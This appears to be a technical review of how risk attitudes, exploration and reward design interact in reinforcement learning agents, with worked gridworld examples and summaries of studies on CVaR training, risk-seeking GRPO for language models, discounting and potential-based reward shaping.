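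An agent can also have a low failure rate because it doesn't attempt the task. In the same grid, an agent with β = −10 stayed away from the cliff and did not try to reach the goal. Researchers therefore need to report how often the agent succeeds as well as how often it fails.

Measuring a failure rate also takes many runs. On our slippery grid, an agent that takes the edge route ten times has a 37% chance of never falling. Ten runs are enough to see which route the agent prefers, but too few to measure how dangerous that route is.

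### Certainty equivalents

A single choice between two routes gives only a bound on an agent's risk aversion. An agent that takes the 15-move detour could have β = −0.05 or β = −1, because both settings lead to the same choice. To measure risk aversion more precisely, a researcher has to vary how much the agent gives up for safety.

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that an agent considers just as good as a gamble. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) defines it as

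u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

where u(x) is the utility of an amount x, and u⁻¹ converts utility back into an amount. For example, a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average of $50. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), an agent with exponential utility and a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 takes the flip over a sure $37 but declines it for a sure $39. Its certainty equivalent is about $38.

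With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent equals the entropic risk measure, apart from the sign convention. An agent with β = −0.2 therefore values the edge route the same as a guaranteed return of −18.2. If the 15-move route were closed, the agent would take the 17-move top row over the edge, but it would take the edge over a safe route of 19 moves. The risk premium is the difference between the mean return of −14.4 and the certainty equivalent, here 3.8 points.

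Researchers can estimate an agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble by varying a sure payoff until the agent switches between the two. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this method on five agents whose risk-sensitivity parameter, β, ranged from −1 to 1. The payoffs at which an agent chose each option about half the time showed its risk premium. The premiums changed with β in the expected direction, but the agent with β = 0, which should have been risk-neutral, appeared slightly risk-averse. The two agents with negative β also chose at random over a wide range of payoffs, so they had no sharp switching point.

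*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) presents a method that infers an agent's risk aversion from its policies in a series of environments. The method selects from a fixed list of possible risk attitudes. If the agent's true attitude is not on the list, the method returns the closest one, possibly with high confidence.

### Preference or ignorance?

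The main weakness of all these behavioural tests is that they don't distinguish an agent's attitude to risk from its knowledge of the risk. An agent on the edge may accept the risk, or it may not have learned of it. After ten trips without a fall, it has only seen the edge give −13, so even an agent that cares only about the worst 5% of outcomes would choose the edge. Similarly, an agent on the detour may dislike risk, or it may have fallen early and rarely gone back to the edge.

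*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that this second kind of ignorance can look like risk aversion. An agent repeatedly chooses between lever A, which always pays 0, and lever B, which pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both levers pay 0 on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either. Yet if an ε-greedy agent slowly reduces ε toward zero while continuing to explore, its probability of choosing A approaches 100%.

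This happens because the agent collects less data on an action when its estimate is too low, so it corrects underestimates more slowly than overestimates. Suppose ε is still 0.1 and the first pull of B gives a reward of −1. B now looks worse than A, so the agent tries it only 5% of the time and waits about 20 rounds on average for another result. If the first reward is 1 instead, the agent chooses B 95% of the time and soon corrects its estimate, which was too high.

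In simulations, the preference for the safe lever lasted a long time even when the risky one paid more on average. Haupt and Narayanan tested two corrections:

- **Optimism** adds ρ√(ln t / N) to an action's estimate, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and ρ sets the size of the bonus. With a large enough ρ, this makes the agent risk-neutral among any number of equally good actions.
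- **Reweighting** divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action. This works for two actions if the agent explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the full probability made the agent risk-seeking.

An agent can also avoid an option because it accounts for its own lack of information. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an agent that has several models of the world and judges each action by the model in which that action does worst. Such an agent can look cautious even if it is risk-neutral.

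For example, suppose such an agent puts the chance of a fall on each move above the cliff at either 0.5% or 1.5%. The mean return of the edge route is −13.7 in the first case and −15.1 in the second. The agent plans for −15.1 and takes the detour. Once it learns the true chance is 1%, it expects −14.4 and takes the edge route, although its attitude to risk has not changed.

Counting falls during training does not distinguish between these explanations either. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varied how agents responded to their own uncertainty about a grid. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically and differed only slightly in how often they fell.

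Researchers should therefore test risk appetite after training, using odds the agent has already learned. On our grid, they could make the agent take the edge route about 200 times, enough to estimate the chance of a fall to within about two percentage points. They could then check that the agent's estimate is close to 9.6%, turn off random exploration and offer safe routes of different known lengths. If the agent still chooses a 17-move safe route instead of the edge route, an inaccurate estimate of the odds is no longer a good explanation.

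## Do agents that take more risk explore more?

Whether risk-seeking agents explore more depends on the kind of risk they seek, because researchers use the term for two behaviours. Agents that favour actions whose outcomes they know little about tend to explore more. Agents that favour gambles with known odds may explore no more than cautious ones, because they can repeat a single gamble without learning anything from it.

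### Optimism about the unknown

An agent that seeks epistemic risk prefers actions whose values it is unsure of. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, built such an agent around the utility function

u(x) = τ(exp(x/τ) − 1)

The curve gets steeper as x grows, so a possible gain counts for more than a possible loss of the same size. This is the entropic risk measure with a positive β of 1/τ, but the agent applies it to its beliefs about the environment instead of to the spread of returns. If those beliefs about a value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is

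μ + σ²/(2τ)

Suppose an agent with τ = 2 estimates that two actions are each worth 10, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second. It values them at 10.25 and 12.25, so it tries the second. As it gathers data, σ² shrinks and the extra value disappears.

The agent also learns τ. Its policy maximises the sum of the reward, the bonus σ²/(2τ), and τ times the policy's entropy, while a second learning rule adjusts τ to minimise that sum. Raising τ lowers the bonus but increases the entropy term. For a single step with policy entropy H, the sum is smallest at τ = σ/√(2H), which makes the bonus proportional to σ. If σ² falls as 1/N, the bonus falls as 1/√N, like the usual count bonus.

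O'Donoghue proves that, under certain assumptions, if an agent solves this problem exactly, the total return it loses grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The practical version, the epistemic-risk-seeking actor-critic (ERSAC), takes approximate steps toward the solution and has no such guarantee. An actor-critic learns a policy and a value estimate side by side.

In DeepSea, these were the largest grids that each agent could solve:

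| Agent | Largest grid solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | About 14 by 14 |
| Actor-critic with a simple bonus for uncertainty | About 50 by 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | About 50 by 50 |
| ERSAC | 100 by 100, with no clear decline |

The number of episodes ERSAC needed grew roughly with the square of the grid's depth. In a longer test at depth 250, ERSAC reached the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs.

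The actor-critic with a simple bonus used the same uncertainty estimates as ERSAC, so the gap between them comes from how each agent used those estimates. But DeepSea has no chance events, so all its uncertainty is epistemic, and the test can't show how an agent would act when outcomes depend on chance.

Agents can also seek too much epistemic risk. In the grid experiment in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, agents that sought more risk lost more return relative to the best policy. The paper attributes this to over-exploration.

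### Blindness to success

If seeking risk can help an agent explore, avoiding risk might hinder exploration. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies one way this happens when agents train to maximise CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes.

The standard method runs a batch of N episodes and updates the policy using only the worst αN. With N = 400 and α = 5%, it uses 20 episodes and discards the other 380, including the best. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

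Their Guarded Maze has a short path and a long one to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR. During CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the method never reinforced taking the long path.

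Most of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, and they all returned −32. This stopped the agent from learning, because the update weights each episode it keeps by R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the return at the boundary of the worst 5%. When all the worst returns are identical, every weight is zero.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. If β is larger than α, they prove that the probability of escaping blindness within n updates is at most

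n exp(−2N(β − α)²)

To escape, the agent needs a batch in which episodes from the barrier make up less than a share α, and this becomes less likely as the batch grows. For α = 5%, a barrier of width β = 25%, batches of 400 episodes and a million updates, the probability of ever getting such a batch is below one in ten million. In the maze, the barrier was as wide as 90%. The theorem tells us little about narrow barriers. With β = 10% and only 250 updates, its upper bound on the probability is above 1, so it doesn't rule out escape.

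The proposed remedy has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts training with α at 100% and lowers it steadily to 5% over the first 80% of training, so that good episodes count early on. The second is a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by having the guard appear more often, and then reweights the episodes to correct for the change. With soft risk alone, the agent learned the short path, because early training was close to risk-neutral. With the sampler alone, it still didn't learn from good episodes. It learned the long path when both were used. The sampler works only if the designer can control some of the training conditions, as in a simulator.

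The failing agent explored enough, at least as measured by visits. It walked the long path many times but learned nothing from it, because the objective discarded the useful experience after the agent had collected it. A coverage measure would therefore have missed the problem.

### Risk-seeking training of language models

A similar idea, with the sign reversed, is now used to train language models. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average and makes the answers with positive scores more likely.

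Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that this often improves a model's typical answer while narrowing its range. They measure range by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@32 of 97%.

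Their method maximises the entropic risk measure of the reward, with a positive β, instead of the average reward. As β grows, this measure approaches the highest possible reward. The score of an answer with reward r becomes

(1/β) (exp(βr) / m − 1)

where m is the average of exp(βr) over the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of 16 answers is correct, its score rises from 0.94 under the ordinary method to 2.14 at β = 2. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the score of the one wrong answer shrinks from −0.94 to −0.43. The ordinary method gives these two prompts equal total weight, while the risk-seeking one gives the hard prompt about five times as much as the easy one.

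Jiang and colleagues first tried this on a choice among 100 options with fixed rewards. The policy started concentrated around an option worth 0.6, while the best option was worth 1. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, and those with β of 4 or more found the best option. But beyond a certain point, a higher β slows learning.

They then trained five language models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, with k up to 1,024 (32 on the largest benchmark). The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models, in percent, averaged over the benchmarks:

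| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

For k above 256, ordinary GRPO left these three models worse than before training, while the risk-seeking version left them better. The trained models also gave more distinct answers. But the risk-seeking version did not beat the original versions of the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, at high k. On the MATH500 benchmark, Llama's pass@32 fell from 89.6% to 78.4% with GRPO and to 83.8% with the risk-seeking version. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these models started.

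Pass@k is a rough measure of exploration when k is very large. Two of the benchmarks come from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a given problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

The risk in this method is also unusual. The same answer always earns the same reward, so rewards vary only because the model chooses randomly what to write. Giving more weight to the highest rewards preserves rare but successful answers, and does not involve a preference for randomness in the outside world. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its own method, ReMax, which rewards a policy for the best of several tries. The paper describes ReMax as addressing limited knowledge of action values, whereas most risk-sensitive methods are designed around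 a preference over the returns themselves.

### The hot stove effect

Exploration and risk-taking can also go together because a third factor lowers both. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes one such factor, the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has worked, so they stop trying an option that started badly and never find out whether it was better than it looked.

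Suppose a risky option pays 3 or 0 with equal chance, and a safe one always pays 1. The risky option averages 1.5, but an agent that tries it once and drops it for good after a 0 abandons the better choice half the time. Keeping a running average does not help. If the agent drops the risky option as soon as its average payoff falls below 1, we calculate a 62% chance that the agent eventually abandons it, because some agents that begin with a 3 later get enough zeros to bring the average below 1.

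Each of these agents picks the option with the higher average reward so far. Most end up preferring a sure 1 to a gamble that averages 1.5, which makes them look risk-averse. If they had to try the gamble ten times before choosing, only 17% would reject it at that point. In this case, more exploration makes an agent look bolder without changing its attitude to risk.

Denrell and March show that the effect biases agents against both risky and novel options. Agents that differ only in how quickly they give up on an option would therefore show a correlation between risk-taking and exploration, even if neither caused the other. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes agents more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

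This can happen even if an agent doesn't abandon an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes learners who try an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After all the tries, the learners' average estimate is −0.141, and 59% of them have a negative estimate. Bad early results affect the final estimate more than good ones because fewer tries follow them.

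Correct statistical reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who take the amount of data into account, hold beliefs that are right on average. But if they sample more after a good start, and both the payoffs and their starting beliefs follow bell curves, most of them still end up with estimates below that average, and a minority with high estimates offsets them. The ε-greedy agents that Haupt and Narayanan studied favoured the safe lever for a closely related reason.

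### Gambling without exploring

When the risk comes from chance in the environment, an agent can take more risk without exploring more, or explore more without taking more risk. In the slippery cliff grid, each move above the cliff has a 5% chance of a fall, which carries a penalty of 15. The edge route has an average return of about −19, so a risk-neutral agent prefers the 15-move detour. A strongly risk-seeking agent (entropic β = 1) values the edge route at −13.5 and takes it every time. It falls on two trips in five and never sees more than 14 of the 38 safe cells. After a few hundred trips, it has almost nothing left to learn about the edge.

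A cautious agent that refuses to enter the ten cells above the cliff can still visit the other 28 (74% of the total) without risk of falling. Caution limits its coverage only where unfamiliar states are also dangerous.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) trained agents in a small grid with a similar choice. The low-risk paths return about 2.99. The riskiest path returns about 2.24 on average, but has a one in eight chance of returning 4.48 and a one in eight chance of returning nothing. Agents that maximised the average of their best outcomes accepted a lower mean for the chance of a higher return. Repeating the gamble doesn't make its outcome any less uncertain, so the preference for it doesn't depend on having anything to discover.

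Taking more risk can even reduce how much an agent finds out. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) compared plans for a robot exploring hazardous ground. The plan expected to yield the most information sent the robot along a dangerous path, and it failed after one of eight planned observations. A lower-risk plan collected all eight. However, when the planner gave too much weight to avoiding risk, the robot explored less. The most useful setting was between these extremes.

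According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), when an agent learns a whole distribution of returns, that distribution reflects both chance in the environment and errors from limited data. A risk-seeking agent that prefers actions with wide distributions may therefore explore at first, while the errors are large, but later favor actions only because their returns vary by chance.

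### Changing the attitude to risk during training

One response is to seek risk early and stop later. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2022) applied this to teams of agents in battles in the video game StarCraft. At first, the agents judged each action by the top quarter of its estimated returns. The researchers then gradually moved this range to either the whole distribution (risk-neutral) or the bottom quarter (risk-averse).

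Agents that started risk-seeking and became neutral won more often than always-neutral agents in six of eight scenarios. Those that became risk-averse won more often than always-averse agents in seven, and neither won in the eighth. The largest gains came in a very hard scenario called MMM2, where starting risk-seeking raised the final win rate from 4% to 52% for agents that became neutral and from almost zero to 61% for those that became averse. Agents that stayed risk-seeking failed in every scenario and tended to move around a lot without attacking.

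The change from risk-seeking to the final setting took at most 50,000 of 8 million training steps, and longer schedules did worse. Oh and colleagues measured win rates and behaviour in battle but not state coverage, so their results show that a short risk-seeking phase can help learning, but not that the agents explored more states. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports faster learning and better final performance from risk-based exploration in cooperative tasks with aleatoric uncertainty.

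An agent can also seek one kind of uncertainty while avoiding another. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty (noise), so it seeks out unfamiliar actions but avoids noisy ones. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) lets the designer choose whether the exploring policy is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or their total. For either method, a single label such as "risk-seeking" would omit the most important setting, which is how the agent treats each kind of uncertainty.

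Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead made the agent less cautious as it gains experience. Their agent evaluates its policy as if an adversary could shift the action probabilities toward bad actions, up to a limit on the KL divergence from the original policy. In one version, the limit is 1/√n after n visits to a state. If two actions are equally likely, the adversary could raise the probability of the worse one to 73% after 81 visits, but only to about 57% after 8,100. A bonus for policy entropy encourages exploration in the meantime.

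Smirnova and colleagues prove that this process converges to the best policy. But in their theorem, the limit is zero in any state with fewer than t/S visits, where t is the number of training rounds and S the number of states. The agent therefore applies no extra caution in the states it has visited least and so knows least about.

### A two-by-two test

To test whether risk-taking and exploration go together in a particular agent, researchers need to vary novelty and danger separately. On most maps, novelty and danger increase together because the agent doesn't know how likely each outcome is in unfamiliar places.

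Suppose an agent trains in many corridors and learns that white floors are safe, while red floors cause a fall 10% of the time. A white corridor always pays 9. A red one pays 10 if the agent gets through and nothing if it falls, so it also averages 9. After training, researchers offer corridors of four kinds:

| | White floor | Red floor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout | Nothing new, no danger | Known gamble |
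| New layout | Novelty without danger | Novelty with known danger |

They turn off random exploration and let the agent choose between two corridors at a time. When the floors match, the choice depends on novelty. When both layouts are familiar or both are new, it depends on danger. The results can then be read as follows:

| Floors match | Novelty matches | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks new | Mostly picks white | Explores but avoids known danger |
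| No preference | Mostly picks red | Gambles without exploring |
| Mostly picks new | Mostly picks red | Does both |
| Mostly picks familiar | Mostly picks white | Avoids both novelty and danger |

Researchers could also have the agent choose between a new red corridor and a familiar white one, to test whether a cautious explorer accepts danger to see something new. They would have to check that the agent still expects a 10% chance of falling when the red floor is unfamiliar, since a wrong estimate can look like caution.

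To test whether risk appetite drives exploration, researchers could train a set of agents that differ only in their risk setting, because a single agent that picks both new and red corridors does not establish a link. If agents with a higher setting choose red corridors more often but new ones no more often, risk appetite does not drive exploration in that environment. If they choose both more often, risk appetite may drive exploration there.

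#### Adding the value of information

An agent may choose a new corridor because it is attracted to novelty or because it expects to use what it learns. The Horizon Task, which psychologists designed for people, separates these two motives by varying how many choices remain. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined data from over 169,000 games played by 1,392 people.

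In each game, a player chooses between two slot machines with different average payoffs. The player must first make four assigned pulls, either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Researchers compare only the first free choice, when players in both conditions have the same information and differ only in how many later choices they can use new information for.

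Suppose a known machine always pays 1, while an unknown machine has a 0.3 probability of paying 2 every time and a 0.7 probability of paying 0 every time. With one choice left, the unknown machine pays 0.6 on average. With six choices left, trying it first and then keeping the better machine yields 7.1 on average, compared with 6 from the known machine alone. A risk-neutral player should therefore try the unknown machine only when enough choices remain.

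Luo and colleagues modelled the probability of choosing a machine as a logistic (S-shaped) function of

(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η

Here ΔR is the difference in average payoffs so far, ΔI is 1 if this machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the other is and 0 if neither is, and B is a preference for one side of the screen. The information bonus α measures directed exploration, and η measures how noisy the choice is. Both α and η were higher when players had six choices. Every machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points, so a preference for more variable payoffs cannot explain the difference.

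The higher noise could have been a pattern that this simple model missed, so the researchers also trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the choices. Even when the networks were given each player's identity, they predicted 81.9% of first choices correctly in the short games and 75.9% in the long ones. The gap was already present in each player's first game. This is consistent with people choosing more randomly when exploration is more useful, although attention, boredom or other unrecorded factors could account for some of the gap.

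The two-by-two test could include the same change. If some new corridors hide a larger payoff, researchers could give the agent either one choice or six. An agent that explores in order to use what it learns should pick new corridors more often when it has six choices. An agent trained to collect a fixed bonus for novelty would pick them just as often on its last choice, when it can no longer use what it discovers.

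## How does the reward change exploration and risk-taking?

Two agents with the same learning algorithm and risk tolerance can explore differently and have accidents at different rates because their rewards differ. A sparse reward is the same on almost every step, usually zero, while a dense reward often changes with what the agent does. Designers choose how sparse or dense the reward is, as well as the penalties for each step and for accidents, the discount factor, and any bonuses for progress or novelty.

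### Sparse rewards

In DeepSea, each extra row halves a random agent's chance of reaching the reward, from one episode in 1,024 with L = 10 rows to about one in 1.1 quadrillion with L = 50. At a million episodes per second, the agent would take 36 years on average to reach the reward with L = 50. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a version in which the action that moves right differs from cell to cell, so an agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

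The sparse reward makes the task hard only for an agent that searches blindly. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that knows the layout and heads for the far corner, but has to learn which action moves right in each cell. This agent needs (L + 1)/2 episodes on average, or about 26 for L = 50.

A reward can be sparse because few actions earn it or because it arrives only after many steps. Vastola and Rajan (2026) studied the two separately in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward by ending close to a target. When few end points earn the reward, learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial error. Their formula predicts how long an agent takes to get within a tenth of the target's effective radius, which also includes the random variation in the agent's actions. Compared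 with an agent that starts two radii away, one that starts four away takes about 46 times as long, and one that starts six away takes about 400,000 times as long.

Dividing the journey into more steps did not slow the agent's progress toward the target. It only added a later phase in which the agent straightened its path. But in this model the agent's final position depends only on the sum of its velocities, so many different sequences of velocities earn the reward, whereas in DeepSea one wrong move forfeits it. A late reward is therefore much less of a problem when the agent can make up for early mistakes.

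A sparse reward may slow learning without changing final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target than with a dense reward for turning the right way. By the end of training, it performed equally well with either reward.

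### A cost for every step

Suppose an agent starts with all its value estimates at zero and receives a reward only at the goal. Until it reaches the goal, every action it tries keeps an estimate of zero, so the estimates don't favor any action. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, each action's estimate falls once the agent has tried it. Untried actions then have higher estimates, so even a greedy agent tries them.

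*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons that compares goal rewards with step penalties. For Q-learning in a task without randomness, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With a penalty for each step, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

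MountainCar shows a similar effect. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested whether returning the agent to its starting point at random times helps it learn. In a version with a larger valley, a penalty of 1 per step meant that exploration no longer limited learning. Agents with different reset rates learned at about the same speed, though the highest rates were slightly harmful.

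A penalty on every step is the same whether an agent acts or does nothing. When MountainCar instead penalizes using force, an agent can avoid the penalty by staying still, so the penalty discourages exploration.

### How a higher price on time buys more risk

A step cost can also make an agent take more risk. On the slippery cliff grid, let each step cost c and let each of the ten moves above the cliff cause a fall with probability p. If we ignore the steps that an early fall saves, the average returns are

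edge route: −13c − F(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

15-move route: −15c

where F is the penalty for a fall. A risk-neutral agent leaves the edge when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of two extra steps, which gives

F > 2c / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

| Chance of a fall per move | Chance of a fall per trip | Penalty needed when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 21 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 201 |

Rarer accidents require larger penalties. If a fall ends the episode early, each threshold rises by about 5.5c.

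Suppose p is 0.01 and F is 30. When the step penalty c is 1, the agent takes the detour and never falls. When c is 2, it takes the edge and falls on 9.6% of trips. Its risk appetite is the same in both cases, but a researcher who counted falls might conclude that it had increased. The choice of route here depends only on the ratio of F to c, so doubling both would not change it.

If the step penalty c is large enough relative to the fall penalty F, the agent will fall on purpose. Stepping from the start into the cliff returns −c − F, while the 13-move route returns −13c, so falling is better whenever F is below 12c. With F = 15, this happens at a step penalty of 2.

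The threshold also assumes that the agent knows p, since a larger penalty cannot affect an agent that has never received it. A much smaller penalty is enough for an agent that knows p and maximises CVaR at 5%. At p = 0.01, such an agent leaves the edge once F exceeds 2. Designers who do not want to decide how much time a fall is worth can limit falls with a separate constraint.

### Discounting

Discounting can make a large, distant reward worth less than a small, near one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between 10 points immediately and 200 points four steps later. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 200γ⁴, which is 5.1 for γ = 0.4 and 12.5 for γ = 0.5. The agent prefers the later reward when γ is above about 0.47.

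Most agents use a higher γ than this, but the same thing happens over longer distances. The discounted value of the 200 points falls below that of the 10 once they are 29 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 299 steps away at γ = 0.99. At those distances, even an agent that has already found the larger reward will choose the smaller one, so further exploration would not help.

Discounting can also hide harm. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch's rewards sum to zero, but their discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 because the later loss is discounted more than the gain.

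On the cliff grid, discounting makes the agent more cautious, although it makes the agent in the previous example more reckless. Most of the possible falls come before the detour's two extra steps would, so discounting reduces the weight of those steps more than the weight of the falls. At p = 0.01 and c = 1, a γ of 0.9 lowers the penalty needed to move the agent off the edge from 21 to about 9.5.

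The best γ also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Samiei and colleagues placed 40 rewards in two clusters on a grid. When the clusters were compact, agents did best with γ = 0.938, which corresponds to planning about 16 steps ahead. When the rewards were more scattered, the best γ was 0.969, or about 32 steps. A higher γ also worked better when there were fewer rewards.

### The size and distance of an undiscovered reward

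Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, calculated how much an ε-greedy agent with a fixed exploration rate ε should explore when a better reward lies at a known distance. The agent moves along a line of sites numbered from 0 to d. It starts at site 0, where it receives a reward of 1 per step. Site d gives R per step, but the agent learns this only when it arrives. After that, if γᵈR is above 1, it heads for site d except when it explores.

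In most cases, the agent's return peaks at an exploration rate of ε = 0 and again at an intermediate rate. With a reward of R = 2.5 and a distance of d = 10, never exploring is best. Raising R to 5 or shortening d to 5 makes some exploration worthwhile.

This happens because the same ε affects both how quickly the agent finds the better reward and how much of its time it spends there. We calculate that an agent with ε = 0.5 needs about 470 steps on average to reach a site 5 away, but about 118,000 to reach one 10 away, because it keeps returning to the near reward. With ε = 0.7, it needs only about 2,700 steps to go 10 sites, but it then spends only about 1 − ε of its time at the better site. If R = 2.5, this agent earns 0.75 per step, less than the 1 per step it would have earned by staying at the near reward. If R = 5, it earns 1.5.

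This conflict makes the best ε change abruptly. As the distance grows, the best ε rises until the distance reaches a critical value, then drops to zero. As R grows, the best ε stays at zero until R reaches a critical value, then jumps. A longer planning horizon lowers the critical R. Slightly reducing a distant reward could therefore drop the best ε from a substantial value to zero.

A second agent can have the same effect, because two agents at the same site split the reward there. Wolfe and Plotkin found that as one agent explores more, the other's best ε can also jump to zero.

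These results apply to an agent that can't change its exploration rate. An agent that stopped exploring after finding the better reward would avoid much of the conflict.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often add rewards for progress (reward shaping), but this can backfire. In lecture slides on shaping, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so without discounting the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent with a reward of this kind rode in circles around its starting point.

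Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. (This F is a shaping reward, not the penalty for a fall.) Moving back takes away what moving forward paid. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum is

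(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change it.

On the ordinary cliff grid, let Φ be minus the number of rows and columns between the agent and the goal. The start then has a potential of −11 and the goal has a potential of 0. Without discounting, every route collects the same 11 points:

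| Route | Original return | Shaping | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | 11 | −2 |
| One row higher | −15 | 11 | −4 |
| Top row | −17 | 11 | −6 |

The same holds from any state along the way. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

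Shaping preserves risk preferences too. From a given start, it changes the return of every episode by the same amount, so the spread of returns and the CVaR ranking of routes stay the same. This requires a potential of zero in the cliff cells, since a fall ends the episode. If those cells had a distance-based potential instead, an agent that fell would collect less shaping reward than one that reached the goal, which would act as an extra penalty for falling and could make the agent take a route farther from the edge.

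#### The same best policy, a different path

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but it can change how the agent learns that policy. For many value-learning agents, shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the starting value estimates, so it changes which actions the agent tries first. A good potential can greatly shorten learning, but it can also reduce coverage because the agent has less incentive to explore.

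Potential-based reward shaping can fail even when the potential is the true value of each state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used this potential on a 25 by 25 grid, which made the shaped reward zero for every best action and negative for every other action. Agents with starting estimates of zero learned quickly, although their performance took longer to stabilise. Agents with starting estimates of 1 or −1 did not learn a good route within 100,000 steps.

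If an agent's value estimates start at 1, every action returns less than estimated, including the best one, so the agent keeps trying the others. If they start at −1, a mediocre action may return more than estimated, and the agent may then keep repeating it. Müller and Kudenko propose compensating for a poor starting estimate by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode. However, early in training, this can make the agent overestimate or underestimate the value of ending an episode.

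### Exploration bonuses that cancel out

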